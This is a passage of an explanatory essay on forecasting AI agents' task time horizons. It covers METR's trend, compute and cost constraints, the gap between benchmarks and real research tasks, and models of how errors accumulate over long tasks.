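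This also means the 2033 date depends heavily on how long a task agents can do when the slowdown begins. Whitfill and colleagues started from the trend as it looked in 2025. On the faster of Malo and colleagues' two trend lines, agents reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in September 2027, before growth in OpenAI's compute was due to slow. The slowdown would then mostly delay later steps, such as doing the same tasks reliably or doing tasks that take a working year.

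The faster line poses another problem for the model. A doubling time of 129 days means that horizons grow about sevenfold a year. With the fixed number of 0.89, compute would have to grow about ninefold a year, roughly twice as fast as in the worked example. At Anthropic, at least, METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Something other than the amount of compute must have contributed.

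### Chips, power and money

Compute could slow down even if companies want as much of it as ever, because the next increase takes longer to build than the last. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* matches the size of an AI company's investment to what the company then has to wait for:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
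| Under $30 million | Rent chips | about 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Significantly upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Long lead times make fast growth risky. If delivery takes two years, a company that wants to quadruple its compute every year must order sixteen times its present capacity now. If delivery takes five years, it must order about a thousand times its present capacity, long before it knows whether its last few orders will pay for themselves. Most companies, and most of their lenders, would rather wait to find out. Compute would then grow more slowly even if chips and electricity were still available. Companies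 may also pause training deliberately, which would have a similar effect on the chart.

Money could also run short. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expects fast growth to slow by default and gives the internet as an example. Internet companies' worldwide revenue doubled every year from 1990 to 2000, when it reached $800 billion. Since then it has doubled at most twice, after adjusting for inflation.

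AI revenue growth has so far sped up. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Much of this came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. Todd thinks it is an open question whether Anthropic can keep up that pace once it makes up most of the market. These figures make a shortage of money less likely in the next year or so, but they don't rule out Erdil's scenario, since internet revenue also looked excellent in 1999. Similarly, METR, working from inside Anthropic, saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto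 freno a la IA* (2026). However, METR changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and isn't confident in this conclusion.

### Is the recent speed a one-time gain?

Some forecasters expect a slowdown even if compute keeps growing. They think horizons have grown unusually fast since 2024 because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to how well it did. Before that, companies used nearly all their training compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since reinforcement learning used so little, companies could increase it enormously without using much more compute in total.

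Suppose a company spends 99 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. If it does ten times as much reinforcement learning, its total rises from 100 units to 109. A second tenfold increase brings the total to 199, which is expensive but possible. A third would bring it to 1,099. After the first two increases, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's whole budget.

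If this is right, the recent acceleration is a jump spread over a couple of years. Say doublings take three and a half months for two years and then go back to seven. The horizon would end up about eleven times as long as on the old trend, two years ahead of schedule, and then grow at the old pace. One-month horizons would still arrive earlier than METR first projected, but anyone who extended the fast stretch to horizons of working years would predict them far too early.

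Forecasters who made this argument in early 2026 expected the slowdown that year or the next, but it hadn't appeared by the spring. At seven months per doubling, the best horizon should have risen from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 to between eight and nine hours in April 2026. METR put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. Both measurements are imprecise, so this is weak evidence against a slowdown. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still described the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly.

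The forecasters may have been a year early, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much compute goes to reinforcement learning. A bigger problem is that the argument would have been just as good in the past. Pretraining alone seemed to be yielding smaller gains after GPT-4, and then reinforcement learning provided new ones. If the long trend has always been a series of one-time gains, predicting a slowdown requires showing that the current one will end and giving a reason to think that nothing will replace it.

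### The cost of running agents

METR's chart doesn't show what the agents cost to run. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that over the seven years of the trend, models grew about 4,000 times larger and came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens (pieces of text) per task. Researchers also made models far more efficient, but he thinks the cost of the best performance may well have grown exponentially along with the horizon.

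This wouldn't matter if costs rose only as fast as task length. If agents do tasks that are three times longer every year, and each task costs three times more, an agent still costs the same fraction of a human wage. But if costs rise faster than task length, agents would be able to do a month's work in METR's sense and yet cost more than hiring a person. Companies would then have little reason to use them, and the trend would depend on someone being willing to pay ever more for each attempt.

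Reinforcement learning could make this worse. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises Ord's argument that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by getting them to think for longer. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. Erdil sees a similar pattern across tasks. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and a thousand times faster at translation, but he estimates that they are less than ten times faster at work like that of OpenAI's research agent. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on longer and more varied work.

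The cost data from METR's own tasks mostly count against Ord's argument. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of agents and people on the same tasks. The ratio of agent cost to human cost at each frontier model's 50% horizon hadn't risen from one model to the next, and among the tasks that models completed, the longer ones weren't relatively more expensive. The strongest evidence came from counting a success only if the agent spent less than a set fraction of the human cost. Even when the limit was 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. If higher spending had been driving the trend, this limit should have flattened it.

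The cost of any fixed level of performance is also falling fast. gu-log reports that Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, replied to Ord with an estimate that it falls by a factor of five to ten each year. On a coding benchmark called Aider, Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the problems cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later. Costs can still rise at the frontier, where agents attempt things they couldn't do before at any price. But a task that is too expensive when an agent first manages it probably won't stay that way for long.

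Ord's worry looks better founded for open-ended work, where there is always more to improve. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six models work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value only below that budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the highest estimate pays for 22 hours of human work, so a person was the better investment beyond about three working days. In this contest, giving the agents a bigger budget was a poor substitute for making them better, though METR stresses that its figure for the human cost is very uncertain, and the contest is a single task.

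A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* raises another objection, based on a post by OpenAI, that the value of what models do is also growing exponentially, so rising costs may be affordable. This holds if agents do things people can't, or finish work much sooner than people would. But for an ordinary month of programming, nobody will pay much more for an agent than for a programmer.

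### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The test on Llama and Qwen supports only half of Whitfill and colleagues' model. It compares models with the same algorithms, so it measures how training compute lengthens horizons. It can't show whether better algorithms need more and more experimental compute, and most of the long delays depend on that.

Suppose algorithms keep improving at their own pace, whatever happens to compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that pace at about 3.5-fold a year, with a very wide interval of roughly 2 to 37. If compute then goes from quadrupling every year to doubling, the growth of horizons slows by about a quarter, rather than by half as in the full model. The doubling time would rise from seven months to a little over nine.

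It is hard to tell from past data which is right, because training compute, experimental compute, staff and spending all grew more or less exponentially between 2018 and 2025, so any of them would fit an exponentially growing horizon. Reinforcement learning seems to have lengthened horizons quickly without total compute growing any faster, which is some evidence against a tight link between compute and horizons. But Erdil argues that most important innovations take a lot of compute to discover and only work at large scale. If so, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would run out of useful discoveries, however good their ideas were.

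The model also leaves out AI's own contribution to research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they treat compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or AI, changes nothing. In an appendix, they let researchers' labour matter too, with a weight of about two thirds against one third for experimental compute. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45%, which is close to the main result, but this is because they assume that labour keeps growing at the rate of OpenAI's staff, 1.6-fold a year.

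AI could make research labour grow much faster than that. By the appendix's numbers, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to cancel out a drop in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. If staff still grow 1.6-fold a year, AI would have to multiply each researcher's productivity by about four every year. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would barely have been enough for one year, and Cunningham and colleagues doubt even that figure, so AI's help in 2026 would probably have softened a slowdown in compute without cancelling it. In a July 2026 METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham took up the feedback loop that Whitfill's earlier model had left out.

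## The view that the benchmark trend does not carry over to real projects

Kokotajlo's curve and Whitfill's model both predict the horizon on METR's chart. Some critics think the horizon is a poor guide to real work, whatever the shape of its trend. The writer Ramez Naam and Gary Marcus accept that agents have become much better at METR's kind of task, but they don't think this carries over to messier jobs. Nathan Witkin doubts that the chart measures much at all. If they are right, the horizon could reach a month while agents still can't do a month of anyone's job. Agents might gain that ability years later, and the chart wouldn't show when.

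### Why people still write their own emails

In 2025, soon after METR's first paper, Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* why AI had automated so little. The best models had time horizons of about an hour, yet billions of people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour to write.

Models could already write a reasonable email in seconds. But the essay's author went through some emails they had received and found that, for every one, AI lacked knowledge it needed to reply. You can't answer an email about a job without knowing whether you want it and when you are free to talk, or follow up on a conversation without knowing what you discussed. It's easy to give a model your calendar, but much harder to give it everything you have said in person.

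This also makes it hard to build a month of work out of short tasks. You could in principle split any job into one-second pieces, but Epoch calls it absurd to conclude that an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, because each piece would depend on what happened in the others.

METR's tasks mostly avoid the problem by putting what the agent needs into the instructions. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes five other differences from real work that METR acknowledges. In METR's tasks, a program scores the result, the agent doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the job, and little changes unless the agent changes it. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

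To find out how much this matters, METR gave each task that takes at least a minute a "messiness" score from 0 to 16. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks this should have been METR's main result. But METR's 2025 paper only covered models up to that spring, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks are. METR found fairly consistent results across levels of messiness.

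But even the messier half of the tasks is quite tidy. Second Thoughts reports that the average messiness score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. So METR's data suggest that the trend holds for somewhat messy tasks, but they don't include tasks as messy as a typical month-long project.

Witkin has other complaints, including that METR timed only about three people per task. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's largest collection, also have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. This probably makes horizons look too long, but it would exaggerate their growth only if newer models had memorised more of the answers than older ones.

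### The price of reliability

In May 2026, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and many people online panicked. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability has always been generative AI's biggest problem. He points out that METR has no data at 95% or 99% success, and that a software engineer may oversee projects that take months or years.

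We can use METR's curve to estimate how much longer agents would take to reach a higher success rate. With the slope calculated earlier for Mythos Preview, the 99% horizon is about 1/220 of the 50% horizon, a gap of almost eight doublings. If horizons double every four months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about two and a half years after they reach 50%. At seven months per doubling, it would take four and a half years.

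These delays are long, but they don't slow the trend as long as horizons at high success rates double as fast as the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has. Marcus could still be right that very high reliability improves more slowly, because nobody has measured it well enough to know.

How reliable an agent must be also depends on how easily someone can check its work. If a programmer can test the result in ten minutes, an agent that fails half the time may still save hours. A month of research is much harder to check, and you may not find out that it failed until you have built something on it.

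### Horizons outside software

By some measures, people can do only about 35% of tasks in the US economy remotely, and software, the source of most of METR's tasks, is a small part of that. Epoch cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu to show how much the choice of field matters. If researchers had measured AI by chess, programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or even a day, even though they couldn't do a day's work in an office.

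Horizons are much shorter in other fields. The tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple jobs on a computer screen, take people a median of about 112 seconds, and people succeed at about 73% of them. When Epoch wrote its essay, the best AI systems succeeded at a little over 40%, although they could already do many programming tasks that take people an hour. Epoch expected them to solve nearly all of OSWorld by the end of 2025.

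In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine benchmarks and Tesla's self-driving software. For many of the benchmarks, METR had only an overall score for each model. In those cases, it assumed that success fell with task length about as steeply as on its own tasks, and calculated the time horizon that would produce that score.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
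| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, maths contests and programming | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

The first two rows show a constant gap. Agents were far worse at using a computer than at programming, but they were improving at about the same rate in both, so their computer use was only about two years behind. Driving was improving much more slowly. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every four months doubles nine times, while one that doubles every 20 months doubles less than twice, so the ratio between them grows more than a hundredfold.

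Benchmark scores may rise faster than performance on real work because benchmarks are cheap to run and grade, which also makes them easy to train on. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at judgment than at coding in METR's own November tests. In 2025, METR said it didn't know whether performance on benchmarks and real tasks differed by a constant factor or improved at different rates.

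A time horizon isn't a useful measure for some work. METR found that models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to how much a job paid.

### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

The best evidence about real work comes from AI companies' records of their own researchers' requests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers requests that staff in its research organisation gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded requests with unclear outcomes and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person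 four to eight hours.

A November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, used a revised method, according to Naam. It reports how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents were much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that from August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

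Agents can be very useful even when they fail this often. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. A researcher can start several agents at once and keep whatever works, which may save a lot of time even if most of the longer attempts fail. But someone still has to choose the tasks and check the results, so the agents aren't doing a month of work on their own.

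*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), by a team that included Peter Kirgis and other Princeton researchers, describes a more direct test of longer projects. The team asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. They knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. Still, the test covered open-ended research, which METR's tidy tasks leave out.

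### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) used company data like these to estimate 80% horizons on real tasks. The estimates were 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model.

Naam compares these horizons with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with an increase of about five ECI points, so a newer model's ECI score gives a rough estimate of its horizon. The estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real horizons. He puts the error in the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than a hundredfold.

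Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, and sometimes the agents' tools break. Naam adjusts for successes that may have been lost in these ways. The adjustment raises OpenAI's figure, but he says it makes little difference to his conclusions.

The nine-hour estimate is less reliable than it looks because it is extrapolated from an index. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, about 12 times Naam's 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents in October were probably better than Mythos Preview, so a fair comparison might give a larger ratio. But some of the 33-fold gap could come from the rule of thumb rather than from a difference between benchmarks and real tasks.

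### How much of the gap is real?

Much of the rest could come from the two sides timing different people. In METR's comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a 16-minute task could take one of METR's testers between 80 minutes and almost five hours. Naam's 33-fold gap would then shrink to somewhere between twofold and sevenfold. Naam knows about this problem but thinks it accounts for at most a factor of about ten, which would still leave a threefold gap.

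It isn't clear how far this explanation applies. OpenAI's September report describes the estimate only as the time "a human" would take, so the estimate may already allow for someone who doesn't know the project. Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't help an employer who wants to replace an employee, because the employee does know the project.

Unclear requests could also create a large gap between benchmarks and real projects. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) point out in *LHAW* that benchmarks for long tasks usually give agents enough information to do the job. They removed information from well-specified tasks to see whether agents would ask for what was missing, and found that leading models varied widely in how well they recovered. An agent that guesses when it should ask has a real weakness, although some requests would be impossible for anyone to complete.

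A few impossible requests can greatly reduce an 80% horizon. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall (0.8/0.9). If success falls as gradually with task length as OpenAI's October figures suggest, the impossible requests would make the 80% horizon nearly three times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 1.4 times shorter. If 20% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete every possible request to reach 80%. The 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the adjustment for impossible requests, which is hard to get right.

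The tasks aren't a random sample of the company's work either. Researchers probably don't give agents jobs they expect the agents to fail, so agents might do worse on the company's work as a whole than on the tasks they are given. This would make the true gap larger than Naam's estimate. The 5-to-18-fold difference between maintainers and contractors would make it smaller, and that effect may well be the bigger of the two, but nobody has measured both at the same company.

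### Is the gap growing?

If the time horizon on real projects trailed the benchmark horizon by a constant factor, month-long work would arrive later, but the real horizon would grow just as fast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about three years if it doubles every seven. Epoch's essay similarly places more weight on METR's doubling time than on the length of task that agents could do at the time.

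Naam also points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. But he thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show whether the gap at Google is growing.

OpenAI's published figures give a rough way to check. We can fit METR's success curve to the two rates for each month, treating the groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale). This gives:

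| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon on real tasks grew at roughly the pace of METR's chart, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. This supports Naam on 80% horizons but not on the trend as a whole. The two horizons could diverge this way if agents were getting much better at hard tasks but still failing some short ones because of problems such as missing context or a bad request.

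The 80% result is very fragile, though. If the March rate for the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, March's 80% horizon would be nine minutes. The 80% horizon would then double in about eight months, while the 50% horizon would double in a little over four. The 80% horizons are also far shorter than any of the tasks used to calculate them. The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since his is adjusted and this one isn't.

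Changes in what researchers delegate could distort both growth rates. OpenAI warned that such changes might explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Suppose agents did only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs with 79% success and writing code for running models with 25% success. If monitoring went from a fifth of their tasks to half, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. But researchers may also give better agents harder tasks that would take a person just as long, and then the figures would understate the improvement. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. The company could separate these effects by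 giving each new model the same set of old requests.

If the October horizons are about right, the date when agents can do a working month of OpenAI's research tasks depends mostly on how fast the real horizon grows:

| Doubling time from October 2026 | 50% success on month-long tasks | 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | late 2028 | late 2029 |
| 7 months | mid-2030 | early 2032 |
| 19 months | 2036 | 2041 |

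These dates may be too early, because they assume that month-long research is like the tasks researchers already delegate, only longer. The observed growth at 50% favours the first two rows, and the case for the third depends on the unreliable 80% figures. Even with a doubling time of four months, agents would reach 50% success on real month-long tasks about a year after September 2027, when the faster of Malo and colleagues' trend lines passes one month. METR's chart needn't show a jump or a bend at either date.

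## Do errors pile up over a long job?

Each of the three views needs an explanation of why agents fail at long tasks. The simplest is that small mistakes pile up. In the error model from earlier, an agent that gets each step right with probability p has a pⁿ chance of getting through n steps. At 99% accuracy per step, its chance of still being on track falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes about 693 steps.

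You could take this to mean that long tasks are hopeless, since even a tiny error rate catches up with the agent eventually. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If s is the success rate you want, the longest task the agent can manage is

H = ln s / ln p

steps, and H grows very quickly as p approaches 1. Going from 90% to 99% per step adds nine points of accuracy and takes the agent from 7 steps to 69 at even odds. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point, and the length grows tenfold again. A benchmark of short tasks would barely register that last improvement. Scores on short tasks can therefore level off while horizons keep doubling, so a plateau in those scores is poor evidence of a plateau in horizons.

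The size of a step is arbitrary. If a step is one minute of human time, a working month has about 10,000 steps. A 50% chance of finishing the month then requires 99.993% accuracy per step, and an 80% chance requires 99.998%, or about one fatal mistake in 45,000 minutes of work.

All this assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the job and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for illustration, then tested whether accuracy does stay the same.

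### Keeping a running total

One experiment used a task that needs no planning, to separate carrying out a plan from making one. The model gets a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total.

The experiment used two families of openly available models, Qwen3 and Gemma3. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had a 50% chance of getting through 69, so the models were becoming less accurate as they went along.

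This could have happened because the record of earlier turns was getting longer, or because it contained the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial records with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes a record contained, the worse the models did. Length alone was hardly a problem for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a long record without mistakes, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suspect it comes from training models to predict text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

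Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. If today's agents did have it, a month of work would be much harder than the simple formula suggests. Reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning, couldn't reliably add up the numbers for more than six words at once, while its reasoning version, R1, could do so for over 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176 at 80% accuracy, which by the formula is about one mistake in 10,000 additions. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

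Self-conditioning may still matter in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed attempts from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20%, 33% and 48% of them. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are rough because it is often unclear which step in a real task was the mistake. The running-total task is stricter than most real work, since one wrong addition counts as failure, whereas a programmer can run a test, find the bug and fix it.

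### A half-life for agents

METR's results make it possible to look for the same pattern in more realistic tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. That is, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of human time, however much of the task it has already done. Its chance of success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope:

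S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one workday therefore has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula fit METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own curve, even though it has one adjustable number per agent and the curve has two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, while METR measured a ratio of about 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

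The constant-hazard formula didn't fit people. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failing had been the same in every minute of a task, they would have succeeded on about one in 256 of the 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than one in five.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which can be written as

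S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton got values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Better models had lower hazard rates overall, but Hamilton found no sign that κ improved with model size. He suggests that agents may need training specifically in lowering their hazard rate over time, as people seem to do, though he warns against reading much into such limited data.

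The shape of the curve matters a lot for months of work. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours attempts a 167-hour task. With a constant hazard, its chance of success is less than one in a thousand. With a κ of 0.6 it is about 6%, and with the human value of 0.37 it is about 19%. If an agent's κ fell from 0.6 to 0.37, it could therefore become about three times as likely to complete a month-long task without any change in its 50% horizon or its point on METR's chart.

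METR's curve gives 12%. Hamilton compared his curve with METR's on 14 models, and each fit better for seven, so we can't tell from these data which curve is right.

### One curve, many possible hazards

Even a perfectly measured success curve wouldn't show how the hazard changes during a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 100 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on about 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of 20-hour tasks. Success drops quickly at first and then much more slowly, so the hazard seems to fall. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks that take ten hours or more, so nearly all its successes at those lengths are on easy tasks.

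Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned it into a general result. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, Z, and the agent's chance of success on it is

exp(−Z × (t/c)^k)

where c sets the time scale. The number k describes how the hazard changes within a task, so a k above 1 means that it rises. Zhao asked which values of k could produce METR's curve, with slope b, if the tasks' difficulties can be spread out in any way you like.

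A slope of b is compatible with every k that is at least b. Mythos Preview's slope is about 0.85, so METR's curve would look exactly the same whether the hazard within tasks was falling slightly (k = 0.9), constant (k = 1) or rising steeply (k = 2). This is because mixing easy and hard tasks makes the overall curve flatter than the curves for individual tasks. A k below b is ruled out because the difficulties would have to average zero, which would mean that the agent never fails at anything.

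Likewise, for Hamilton's curve, a κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6, so it doesn't show that agents become safer as a task goes on. Zhao acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, but this result follows in a few lines from long-established theorems.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these possibilities. If the runs are independent, the chance that two both succeed is the square of the chance that one does. In Zhao's formula, squaring doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times longer. With a constant hazard, this factor is 2, so succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. The factor is smaller if the hazard rises during a task and larger if it falls.

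Zhao estimated the factor from METR's published runs. For the leading models, it was between about 1.2 and 1.7, which points to a rising hazard. Claude Opus 4.6 had a factor of about 1.45, or a k of about 1.9. Runs launched together could share a technical fault, which would make their results agree too often, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. On METR's original tasks, TH1.0, the 95% intervals for all five leading models still excluded a constant hazard. On the newer TH1.1 tasks, the intervals for three out of five models did.

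The result is fragile, though. When Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, the intervals for all ten leading models included a constant hazard. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. Runs of the same task must be independent, long tasks must have the same spread of difficulties as short ones, and METR must not have chosen which tasks to repeat in a way that distorts the comparison. METR's curve must also have the right shape.

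Even then, a k of 2 may only mean that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent, not that agents make mistakes more often as they go along. The second reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is like a one-hour task. Zhao suggests testing this by giving agents the same task cut off at several lengths. For now, there is no good evidence that an agent that has got through the first week of a month-long job is less likely to fail in the later weeks.

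Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If each run had succeeded independently, at the rate the curve gives for a task of that length, only about 60% of the sets would have been unanimous. An agent that fails through occasional bad luck should succeed on some runs and fail on others, so the high agreement suggests that, on many tasks, the agent either can do the task or can't. Longer tasks may then be harder mainly because they contain more things that an agent might not be able to do at all.

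### The horizon that a month requires

Whatever the cause of the failures, an agent needs a 50% horizon much longer than a job to complete that job reliably. With a constant hazard, an 80% chance of completing a working month of 167 hours requires a 50% horizon of 167/0.322, or about 520 hours. On METR's curve, Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is about 5.2 times its 80% horizon, and at that ratio the same goal requires a 50% horizon of about 860 hours.

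The table gives the required 50% horizon in hours and, in brackets, the number of doublings needed to reach it from 16 hours. The last column uses the Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6.

| Task and success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Weibull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month, 50% | 167 (3.4) | 167 (3.4) | 167 (3.4) |
| One month, 80% | 520 (5.0) | 860 (5.7) | 1,100 (6.1) |
| One month, 99% | 11,500 (9.5) | 37,000 (11.2) | 190,000 (13.5) |
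| Three months, 50% | 500 (5.0) | 500 (5.0) | 500 (5.0) |
| Three months, 80% | 1,600 (6.6) | 2,600 (7.3) | 3,300 (7.7) |
| Three months, 99% | 35,000 (11.1) | 110,000 (12.7) | 580,000 (15.1) |

The choice of curve makes little difference at 80% success. If horizons keep doubling every four months, with no break in the trend, AI would reach 80% success on tasks one working month long in the first half of 2028, between 20 and 24 months after May 2026, under all three curves. For 99% success, the dates range from mid-2029 to late 2030, though Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

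Agents may already be further along. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update put the best models at about a working week. The figure is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks, but if it is right, every entry in the table is about 1.3 doublings closer. The shape of the curve could also change as horizons grow. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of statistical method as agents solved more of its tasks.

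### Catching and repairing mistakes

An agent can work for longer by repairing more of its mistakes, even if it makes them just as often. In the step model, an agent that goes from repairing half its mistakes to repairing 95% makes a tenth as many fatal ones, so its horizon becomes ten times as long. That is 3.3 doublings, nearly enough to go from 16 hours to a month of work.

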